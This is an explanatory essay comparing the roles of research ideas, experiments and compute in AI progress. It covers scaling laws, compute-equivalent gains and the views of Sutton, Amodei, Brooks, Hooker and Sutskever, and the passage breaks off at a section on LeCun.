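# Research Insights, Experiments and Compute as Causes of Progress in AI Capabilities

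## What is being compared, and how gains are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since the early 2010s. In that time, developers trained them with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, or compute. They also gathered more and better data, ran many experiments and found better ways to build and train the systems. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed, and the contributions are hard to separate because the inputs grew together. Much of the debate concerns research insights, meaning new ideas about how to build or train AI systems that improve results beyond what more compute alone would give. Most of the measurements are of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

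### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. The network's architecture specifies what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input most relevant to the word being processed.

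*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, then filter it and remove duplicates. During pre-training, the network predicts this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights in response to each batch of errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

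An idea can enter at any of these stages. Suppose a researcher suspects that near-duplicate web pages waste training time. She trains two small models, one on the raw text and one on text without the near-duplicates, and compares them. If the model trained on the filtered text performs better, she repeats the comparison with larger models, and if the advantage persists, her employer uses the filter in the next big training run. Coming up with the idea takes few resources, but the comparisons take chips and weeks, and the final run takes far more chips.

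Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. It is roughly 6ND for a network with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Epoch's estimates as 1.9 × 10^21 for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a ratio of about 10,000.

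Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. Most efficiency measurements leave it out. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that this can overstate or understate a gain. An automated search for a better architecture may reduce the compute needed for the final run but use a lot of compute itself. A change that makes training less sensitive to its settings may prevent many failed runs but barely reduce the compute needed for the successful one.

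### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers usually compare two ways of training by the loss of the resulting models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average, over tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.5 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in twelve.

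A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of transformers falls as a power of whichever of these is the limiting one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a later version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

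$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the error from having too little data (D). A developer with a fixed budget does best by balancing N and D so that neither error dominates. With that balance, the loss above E falls as a small power of compute.

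The compute needed to reduce loss depends heavily on the exponent. The Hoffmann fit gives an exponent of about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on different text with much smaller models, at which halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times the compute. Because of such differences, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

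### Compute-equivalent gain

A 0.1 reduction in loss is hard to compare with a five-point gain on a mathematics test, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into compute. They apply an improvement to a model trained with compute C and measure its performance. They then estimate the training compute C′ that the model would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvement. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

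Gundlach and colleagues write the same idea as a function of compute. Method B has a gain of f(C) over method A if a model trained with B using compute C/f(C) performs as well as a model trained with A using compute C. If B needs a third of the compute to match A, f(C) is 3.

Hernandez and Brown's comparison of two translation systems illustrates the calculation. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A 2017 transformer matched it about a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. Dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by a fifth of 3.3 × 10^18 gives a gain of 61.

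That figure covers everything that changed between the two systems. To measure a single component's contribution, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes the component or reverts it to an earlier version. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They replaced its modern method of encoding word order with the one from the original transformer, then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The modern method was about 1.44 times as efficient.

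The size of a gain depends on the older method used for comparison, the amount of compute and the test. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their gains grow with training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, which OpenAI post-trained on human examples and ratings, improved at following instructions as much as it would have with more than 3,900 times the compute, but had no gain on many other language tests. Both results are valid for the tests used, but it would be odd to say that the technique is worth 3,900 times the compute in general.

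The measure also fails when the older method stops improving before it reaches the newer one's level. No amount of compute then makes the two equal, so the gain is undefined. When a system does something for the first time, there is usually no older system to compare it with, so the measure tends to miss the ideas behind new capabilities. Hernandez and Brown think this kind of omission is large and expect their own figures to understate progress because of it.

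### Effective compute and the share due to ideas

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. Hernandez and Brown illustrate it by imagining the methods of 2012 scaled up until they match the models of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but no cleverer techniques. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute used in the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this part of their paper speculative, since the 25-fold figure came from image recognition alone.

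Suppose a developer obtains ten times as much training compute, along with two improvements that have gains of 2 and 1.5. If everything combines fully, effective compute rises by a factor of 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30. Dividing the credit requires quantities that add, so analysts take logarithms of the factors, which turns the product into a sum.

| Source | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
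| More compute | 10 | 1.00 | 68% |
| Improvement with a gain of 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Improvement with a gain of 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 12% |
| Together | 30 | 1.48 | 100% |

The share due to ideas is log 3 / log 30, or about 32%. Ho and colleagues apply the same method to the field's actual history. For example, they compare the transformer's estimated gain of about 7-fold with a total software gain of about 20,000-fold, and credit the transformer with log 7 / log 20,000, or roughly 20% of the gains from algorithms.

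Shares of the fall in loss, however, depend on the order in which one counts the factors. In the example, with the exponent of 0.154, ideas account for 27% of the fall if one adds compute first and 38% if one adds ideas first. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) addresses this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders. Here the average is again about 32%, though in more complex models the two methods can give different shares.

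A more serious weakness is the assumption that improvements do not interfere with each other. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by reverting four components of a modern transformer together. Multiplying the separate ablation results predicted a combined gain of 3.55, but they measured 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in the Model T, so the swap exaggerates what the new engine contributed. For a developer with ten times the compute, ideas would get 35% of the credit if the software gain were 3.55, and 11% if it were 1.33. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues get a gain of 2.7 when they use individual training curves instead of fitted scaling laws, which would put the share at 30%. These results come from very small models, but they are a good reason to read "30 times" in the example as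 "up to 30 times".

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model looks remarkably efficient, but the usual count leaves out the compute used for the larger model. Epoch AI adds that distillation does not let a developer surpass the best existing model on the same budget, whereas a true rise in effective compute would.

### Why the inputs are hard to separate

The table lists compute and ideas separately, but developers find out which ideas work by running experiments, which use compute. Small experiments are not always enough. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas may look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Reinforcement learning from human ratings would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, so a developer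 without larger models might have tried it and reasonably given it up. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute hinder the discovery of ideas as well as their use.

Some ideas matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. Hernandez and Brown observe that the size of a training run depends partly on money to buy chips and partly on the science of making so many chips work usefully on one problem. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that the transformer is one of these ideas. If it gave developers a convenient way to use large amounts of compute, then some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to compute would not have happened without the transformer. Statistics are of limited help in separating the effects of new methods from those of larger budgets, because developers adopted both at about the same time. Ho and colleagues list this among the reasons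 for their wide error bars.

### Past shares, marginal value and counterfactual value

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The log shares above divide the improvement between two past dates among the inputs. They are a poor guide to marginal value, which is how much a bit more of one input would add today. A company whose researchers have hundreds of untested ideas and too few chips would gain most from more chips, even if ideas had accounted for most of its progress so far. If the company instead had idle chips and nothing promising to run on them, it would do better to hire.

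The counterfactual value of an idea is what would have been lost without it. In the worked example, removing the improvement with a gain of 2 reduces the rise in effective compute from 30 times to 15, provided nothing else changes. But if the developer could use the tenfold compute only because of that improvement, the rise is just 1.5 times. And if a competitor would have found it six months later, the loss is a six-month delay. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies this reasoning to the transformer. If nobody had invented it in 2017, it would have been very hard to miss by 2026, because even a badly built one would by then clearly beat the older designs. An idea can therefore account for a large share of past gains even if its absence would have delayed them by only some years. Records of past models are not enough to determine counterfactual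 value. As Epoch AI notes, they do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 ten times with the techniques of its day.

Forecasters often project effective compute forward, so they need to know where its growth comes from. If most of the growth comes from physical compute, the forecast depends on chips, electricity and money. If much of it comes from ideas that work at any scale, progress could continue after spending levels off.

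Proposals to limit compute raise the same issue. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 100 times the cap would fit under it in a little over four years, so the drafters also want to restrict research into algorithms. If the fall in required compute depended largely on growing training runs, the cap would keep such capabilities out of reach for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary.

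When a laboratory decides whether to publish a method, both the size of the gain and who can use it matter. Publishing an improvement that works at every scale also helps competitors with small budgets, while publishing one that works only in very large training runs mostly helps the few developers who can afford them.

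## The case for compute and large-scale experiment

People who think compute is the main cause of AI progress make two separate claims. The first, about training, is that general methods with a lot of compute beat clever methods with less. The second, about research, is that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work in a large model, so developers need chips to test them. A person can accept the second claim and still think that ideas matter a great deal, because the experiments are meant to find good ones.

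### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, made the best-known case for the claim about training in his two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

The argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually treat the available compute as fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge of the task as one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge. A researcher could in principle pursue both approaches, but according to Sutton, people have limited time and become attached to one of them, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a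 system in ways that make extra compute less useful.

Sutton gives four main cases. In chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game's structure, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Researchers who had favored the human-knowledge approach objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in computer Go 20 years later. Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but success came from search at scale together with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to judge which positions are good.

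In the 1970s, the American military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once designed systems to look for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks keep little built-in structure beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image so the network can recognise an object wherever it appears.

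Sutton sees the same pattern in all four. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search or learning. He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods that let the machine discover structure itself.

Sutton's cases are good evidence about which kind of method works best in the long run, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from compute, since the winning programs also used new techniques. He also picked prominent successes, so his history leaves out any cases where researchers gave a general method more compute and saw little improvement.

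### The big blob of compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he has held much the same view since 2017, when he set it out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that cleverness and new techniques do not matter very much, and that only about seven things do: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can "scale to the moon", and two factors that keep the calculations numerically stable.

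This claims less than its name suggests. Compute and the length of training are largely the same thing, since longer training uses more compute. The other items are conditions that researchers had to work out how to meet. Amodei's example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, and it generalised broadly. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression on an example it had never seen. GPT-2 was also larger, so the example does not separate the effect of broader data from that of scale, but Amodei credits the data.

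Amodei now makes the same claim about reinforcement learning. Companies have published charts in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises with the logarithm of training time. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 training steps adds ten points, the next ten points require training to 100,000 steps. Amodei says that Anthropic sees this pattern across a wide variety of tasks. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as Patel pointed out, there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026), an essay by a researcher who has trained models, similarly argues that clear scaling laws exist only for the relation between model size, the amount of a given kind of text and the loss on that text, and that people apply the idea far more widely.

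Sutton is himself sceptical of language models, and Patel put a version of his objection to Amodei: a system that could learn as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and practice environments to learn to use Excel, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people do not. He suggested that training lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution, since a network starts from random weights and a brain does not. He also guessed that the puzzle probably does not matter, because models already learn well from material in their input, and because developers use practice environments to build general skills, much as they use varied text in pre-training. This explains why a model could need so much data and still become very capable, but it does not rule out a better learning algorithm that would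 need far less.

The strongest evidence for the compute view is its track record. In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues found in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error falls as a power law as training sets grow. Yet when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, many researchers thought it a waste. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most found the paper disappointing, because so much extra scale had brought only moderate gains on tests. Amodei puts his own confidence in scaling in 2019 at about 50%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes GPT-3's writing as qualitatively better than GPT-2's, with signs of concepts that the smaller model lacked. The people who bet on scale were right when most of their colleagues were wrong, and a correct prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards.

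Bengio and colleagues say that the relation between scale and performance has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but that it could break down with more compute or data than anyone has used. They also point out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. Lower loss did not make the model valuable enough to customers to keep it on sale.

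### Trial and error at scale

The claim about research starts from how little theory there is. Hestness and colleagues could measure how steeply error fell, but wrote that theoretical work had not yet explained the slopes. Similarly, a researcher with a new optimiser or a new kind of layer can give reasons why it should help, but cannot calculate whether it will.

Scaling laws seemed to offer a way round this, since a developer could study small models cheaply and extrapolate to large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes such extrapolation as difficult, citing a 2025 literature survey that found that scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce and that those built from small models were unreliable.

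Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel in a 2024 interview that many people have long lists of ideas, and the hard part is deciding which to pursue on very imperfect information. Researchers try an idea at several scales and look at the trend, but "you never actually know if the trend will hold". Some changes that help at small scale hurt at larger scale. Patel said that for every smooth curve in a published report there must be many runs that went flat, and Douglas agreed.

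Douglas also said that every pre-training team has to decide how to divide its compute between research and scaling up the best method found so far. A team that puts everything into improving efficiency at small scale may drift towards methods that will never work in a large model, and not notice until it trains one. Large runs therefore test whether methods work at scale, as well as producing models for release.

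A trick might fail to transfer to large models because it fixes a weakness they do not have. Extra guidance on grammar, for example, could help a small model but be useless to one that has already learned grammar from its data. A trick may also clash with other parts of a big training system. One improvement might need the network's internal numbers in a particular format, while another gets its speed from keeping them in a different one. The developer would then have to drop one or find a clever way to combine them, and testing each improvement alone would not have revealed the problem.

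It is harder to notice when an idea that fails in small experiments would have worked at large scale, because researchers abandon it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and reports that compute-dependent improvements brought minimal benefit or hurt performance in tests. These findings support the idea that some advances help only in large models.

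If ideas need testing at close to full size, research becomes expensive. Suppose a developer trusts only tests that use at least a hundredth of the compute of the final run. A hundred such tests use at least as much compute as the final run, and when the final run grows tenfold, so does the minimum compute for each test. This would explain why developers devote so much compute to experiments. The AI news site Transformer quotes the analyst Josh You as saying that the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training recipes work best.

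Small experiments are still useful because some methods that work at small scale keep working at larger ones. Developers still use transformers, for example, which researchers first tried at a tiny fraction of today's scale. But the methods still in use are little evidence of how many others failed as models grew. Small tests therefore seem informative but noisy, with more noise the further the test is from the scale of the final run.

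### Taste as something learned from experiments

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging which results will hold at larger scale. Some researchers clearly have more of it than others, but people who stress experiments don't see this as evidence for ideas over compute, because they think researchers acquire taste by watching experiments succeed and fail. Someone who has seen 50 promising changes lose their advantage in larger models gets better at guessing whether the next one will too.

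On this account, research taste behaves like a stock of capital. It builds up as a researcher or team observes results, and it loses value partly because people forget but mainly because the field moves on. Good intuitions about translation systems from 2016, for example, are of limited use for reinforcement learning on large models. Experiments therefore both test current ideas and teach researchers to choose better ones later. Without access to large runs, even a brilliant newcomer would lack the experience that taste depends on, and a veteran would slowly fall behind.

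Thinking harder about which experiment to run helps somewhat, but a simple model suggests that the returns shrink quickly. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and a researcher who thinks for longer comes up with more ideas and can always spot the best. The best of 10 ideas is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before. The model underestimates the returns in that people refine earlier ideas instead of starting afresh each time, but it also overestimates them because nobody can always spot the best idea without testing it.

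The evidence for this account is mostly practitioners' experience. The account also allows for differences in how quickly people learn. Two researchers who watch the same 50 experiments will not develop equally good judgement, and a team that learned twice as much from each experiment would need fewer of them.

### The ideas that made compute usable

An obvious difficulty with Sutton's argument is that search, self-play, hidden Markov models and deep learning were all ideas. He partly concedes this when he writes that the older work in speech recognition proved wasteful once massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", because finding that means was research.

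Beren explains what it took for language models, while warning that his account simplifies and rests partly on practitioners' tacit knowledge. Making a model bigger is trivial to try, he points out, so if that had been enough, the field would have discovered scaling much sooner. Five things had to work at the same time:

- The objective has to reward an ever closer match to the data, with no shortcut. Predicting the next token does this, whereas a network can sometimes do well at sorting images into categories without capturing much of what is in them.
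- The data must be complex enough that there is always more to learn, but not so random that nothing is learnable.
- The architecture has to carry a usable training signal through many layers. In theory a network with just two layers can represent any mathematical function, but in practice it would be hopelessly inefficient.
- The optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the weights, has to keep reducing the loss without becoming unstable. Many fail, including the plain version of an older method called stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Beren says that scaling became possible only with an optimiser called Adam and its successors.
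- The engineering has to keep a very large number of chips working together. Now that researchers have done most of the work on the other four, this is often the largest challenge.

Amodei's list overlaps heavily with this one, since both include an objective that scales, broad data and numerical stability. Amodei and Beren describe the same history, but Amodei emphasises that compute drives progress once these conditions hold, while Beren emphasises how hard it was to meet them. If any one of them had been missing, much of the extra compute would have achieved little, so it makes little sense to credit either the optimiser or the chips alone for a given model.

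Sutton's defenders reasonably reply that he claimed the ideas that last are general ones, with few assumptions about the task, not that ideas are worthless. Beren gives a reason to expect this. A small model cannot capture the whole structure of its data, so building in part of that structure by hand speeds up learning. But no hand-made assumption matches the world exactly, and with enough compute and data, the mismatch hurts performance more than the assumption helps. The transformer fits this account well because its attention mechanism lets every token interact with every other, with almost no built-in assumptions about which interactions matter.

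The general ideas may also be easy to replace. Beren suspects that the transformer is only the first of a class of architectures that are expressive enough and can train on many chips at once. If so, the field needed one of these architectures, but it didn't have to be the transformer. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the group that ran the ablations in tiny models, goes further. It attributes most of the efficiency gains it estimates to scale-dependent innovations, and so suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may be the result of scaling.

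### Brooks and the cost of human ingenuity

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that the systems Sutton admires still depend on human ingenuity, which has only moved elsewhere. His main example is convolution, through which engineers built into image networks the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He says a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

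Brooks then cites researchers who showed that a few pieces of tape could make a network for autonomous driving classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and they see red as red in different lighting. Brooks argues that if the network learned this from many more images, people would still be supplying the same knowledge through the training set and its labels. People also choose each network's architecture and training procedure.

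Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Sutton, who himself mentions convolution as one of the few things that survived. Beren treats it as a special case, a strong assumption that happens to match how images and sounds arise physically, and notes that it is much rarer in language. The general-purpose transformer also needs far less design work for each new task than the systems Brooks had in mind. Brooks's point about data, however, looks stronger now than it did in 2019. Web text was almost free, but developers now want models to learn skills that are rare on the web. Beren describes a huge industry that pays people to perform difficult tasks and record their reasoning as training data.

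Brooks also attacked Sutton's premise of ever cheaper computation. Moore's law was slowing, he wrote, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, against 20 for a human brain. He had a point about Moore's law, which according to the magazine Asterisk has either stalled already or will soon hit physical limits, depending on the measure. But training compute rose 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in the four years after Brooks's essay, because companies bought more chips and spent far more money on them. Sutton's forecast of abundant compute held up through this increased spending, which cannot continue indefinitely in the way he expected prices to fall.

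### Hooker on the decline of scaling

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, accepts that scaling worked for a time but argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that it is becoming less effective. She points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that she also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found that such cases followed a systematic trend. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, distillation and letting a model reason step by step. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and that many abilities improve irregularly.

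In *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, Hooker told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) that "most labs won't quadruple the size of their model each year" because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". She raised the money for a company that aims to build cheaper, more adaptable models, so she has a commercial interest in being right. Amodei has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion, because his company spends heavily on compute.

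The best answer to Hooker's examples is that they compare models by number of parameters rather than by training compute. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology observed that developers were making models smaller but training them for longer. By the 6ND rule, an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22.5 times as much text. The small models were also newer, with better data and methods, and a large model with the same improvements might be better still. The examples are strong evidence that software improved and that size alone is a poor guide to ability, but weak evidence that a developer gains little from more compute today.

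Other researchers dispute that pre-training has saturated. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that "pre-training isn't dead", and that companies had paused it because training models to reason temporarily gave a better return. Amodei told Patel that pre-training was still producing gains. Researchers also disagree about where to use compute. Hooker told Kahn that compute brings much more benefit when a model is answering questions than in pre-training. That is an argument against giant training runs, but a company that followed it could still need many chips.

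### If compute stops growing

A slowdown in compute growth would be the clearest test between these people's views, but compute has grown throughout the period they argue about. A slowdown may come soon. Amodei told Patel that if he bought $1 trillion of compute for 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, estimates that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would then take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* models a gentler slowdown, in which each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the wait for more.

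Someone who credits compute with most of the gains would expect progress to slow sharply if growth in compute slowed. Better data and training objectives would still help, but they contribute less. Developers could delay the slowdown by moving chips from other uses to training. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. Someone who stresses trial and error would worry that the chips might come from the experiments that produce the next improvements.

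Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the dependence into a model. They forecast the time horizon, a measure of how long a task (in human working time) an AI system can complete. A simplified version of the reasoning needs only growth rates. Suppose the horizon's growth rate depends on the growth of training compute and of algorithmic efficiency:

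$$g_H = a\,g_C + b\,g_A$$

If efficiency improves only because developers have more compute for research, then in the long run its growth is some multiple k of compute growth, and

$$g_H = (a + bk)\,g_C$$

Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double. This conclusion depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress needs growing compute, which people who stress the role of ideas would deny.

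Even on the trial-and-error view, a freeze would not stop progress at once. Developers would still run as many experiments each year as before, and researchers would keep finding ideas, though more slowly as they used up the easy ones. If final runs stopped growing, researchers could also test each change at close to its intended scale, so fewer changes would fail when scaled up.

Brooks and Hooker would expect a smaller loss from a compute shortage, because they think it would push more researchers to make smarter use of limited compute. Transformer credits this kind of work for surprising improvements in models such as DeepSeek's and Anthropic's Haiku. Brooks and Hooker would be right if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling at the same rate for years after the supply of chips levelled off.

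Sutton's case against built-in knowledge depends on compute becoming much cheaper within a few years. If compute were constant, he writes, using human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance". If compute stopped growing permanently, researchers would, by his argument, have a reason to return to the hand-built methods he warned against.

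## The case for ideas

People who stress ideas agree that more compute makes models better, but they argue that the amount of improvement depends on what developers run on the chips. In their view, a few ideas increased that improvement so much that extra hardware could hardly have replaced them.

### Two ideas that changed what compute could buy

Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, the best known being the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Each step depends on the one before, so the work is hard to spread across many chips. The summary also has a fixed size, so the network tends to lose details from early in a long passage.

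The transformer removed both constraints. During training it processes all the words of a passage at once, and its attention mechanism can draw directly on any earlier word. Processing words in parallel suits chips that do many calculations at the same time. Developers could now use more chips to train larger models on more text, so people who stress ideas see the scaling of the following years as partly a result of the transformer.

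The other idea was to train models to reason with reinforcement learning. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text, but people rarely write down every step of their thinking, including the wrong turns. With reinforcement learning, developers give the model a problem and let it work through many steps, sometimes thousands, before it produces a solution. They grade the solution and use the score as a training signal for every step that led to it. Nobody has to write out the reasoning, as long as someone or something can check the answer. The model can learn useful habits such as checking its work, and developers can get better answers by letting it think for longer.

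Forethought thinks this was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, but it depended on earlier spending on compute. In a hundred attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds one time in ten produces about ten successes to learn from, while a model that succeeds one time in a million will almost certainly produce none.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he divided the field's recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many different things, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers".

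According to Sutskever, companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. More compute and data reliably gave a better model, while money spent on researchers might produce nothing. Everyone therefore did much the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". But the supply of text for pre-training is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

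Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and also does very well. The second will probably have the better career, and models are like the first, but with even more practice. Evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so efficiently, since it had hundreds of millions of years to prepare them. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and these are too recent for evolution to have had the same effect. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, which researchers could find. He allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case the problem might be harder.

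Sutskever also discussed a smaller idea, the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately to avoid that approach. Sutskever thinks developers could achieve the same results without value functions, only more slowly, so they would mainly save compute. He regards better generalisation as more fundamental.

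Sutskever argued that research does not need the largest computers, pointing out that AlexNet used two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computing power to demonstrate them convincingly, which he thinks is no longer the main obstacle. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had confirmed its value at larger and larger scales. He also asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer, and cited estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that his rivals divide their research compute among many products and projects, and that proving a new idea does not take the maximum scale. This reasonably addresses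 how much compute a good idea needs, but it doesn't explain how to pick that idea out of the 50.

The chip company Nvidia has since invested $5 billion in SSI, bringing its total funding to $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* In July 2026, SSI also gained access to Nvidia's new hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The added money and hardware fit Sutskever's prediction of research with big computers, but they don't show whether his ideas work. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes a first model that can update its weights as it reads, but relies largely on rumour.

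### LeCun's case for a new paradigm

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who left Meta in 2025 to start AMI Labs, wants to replace language models as the route to human-level intelligence. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said the industry was counting on language models to reach it and called this "complete BS".

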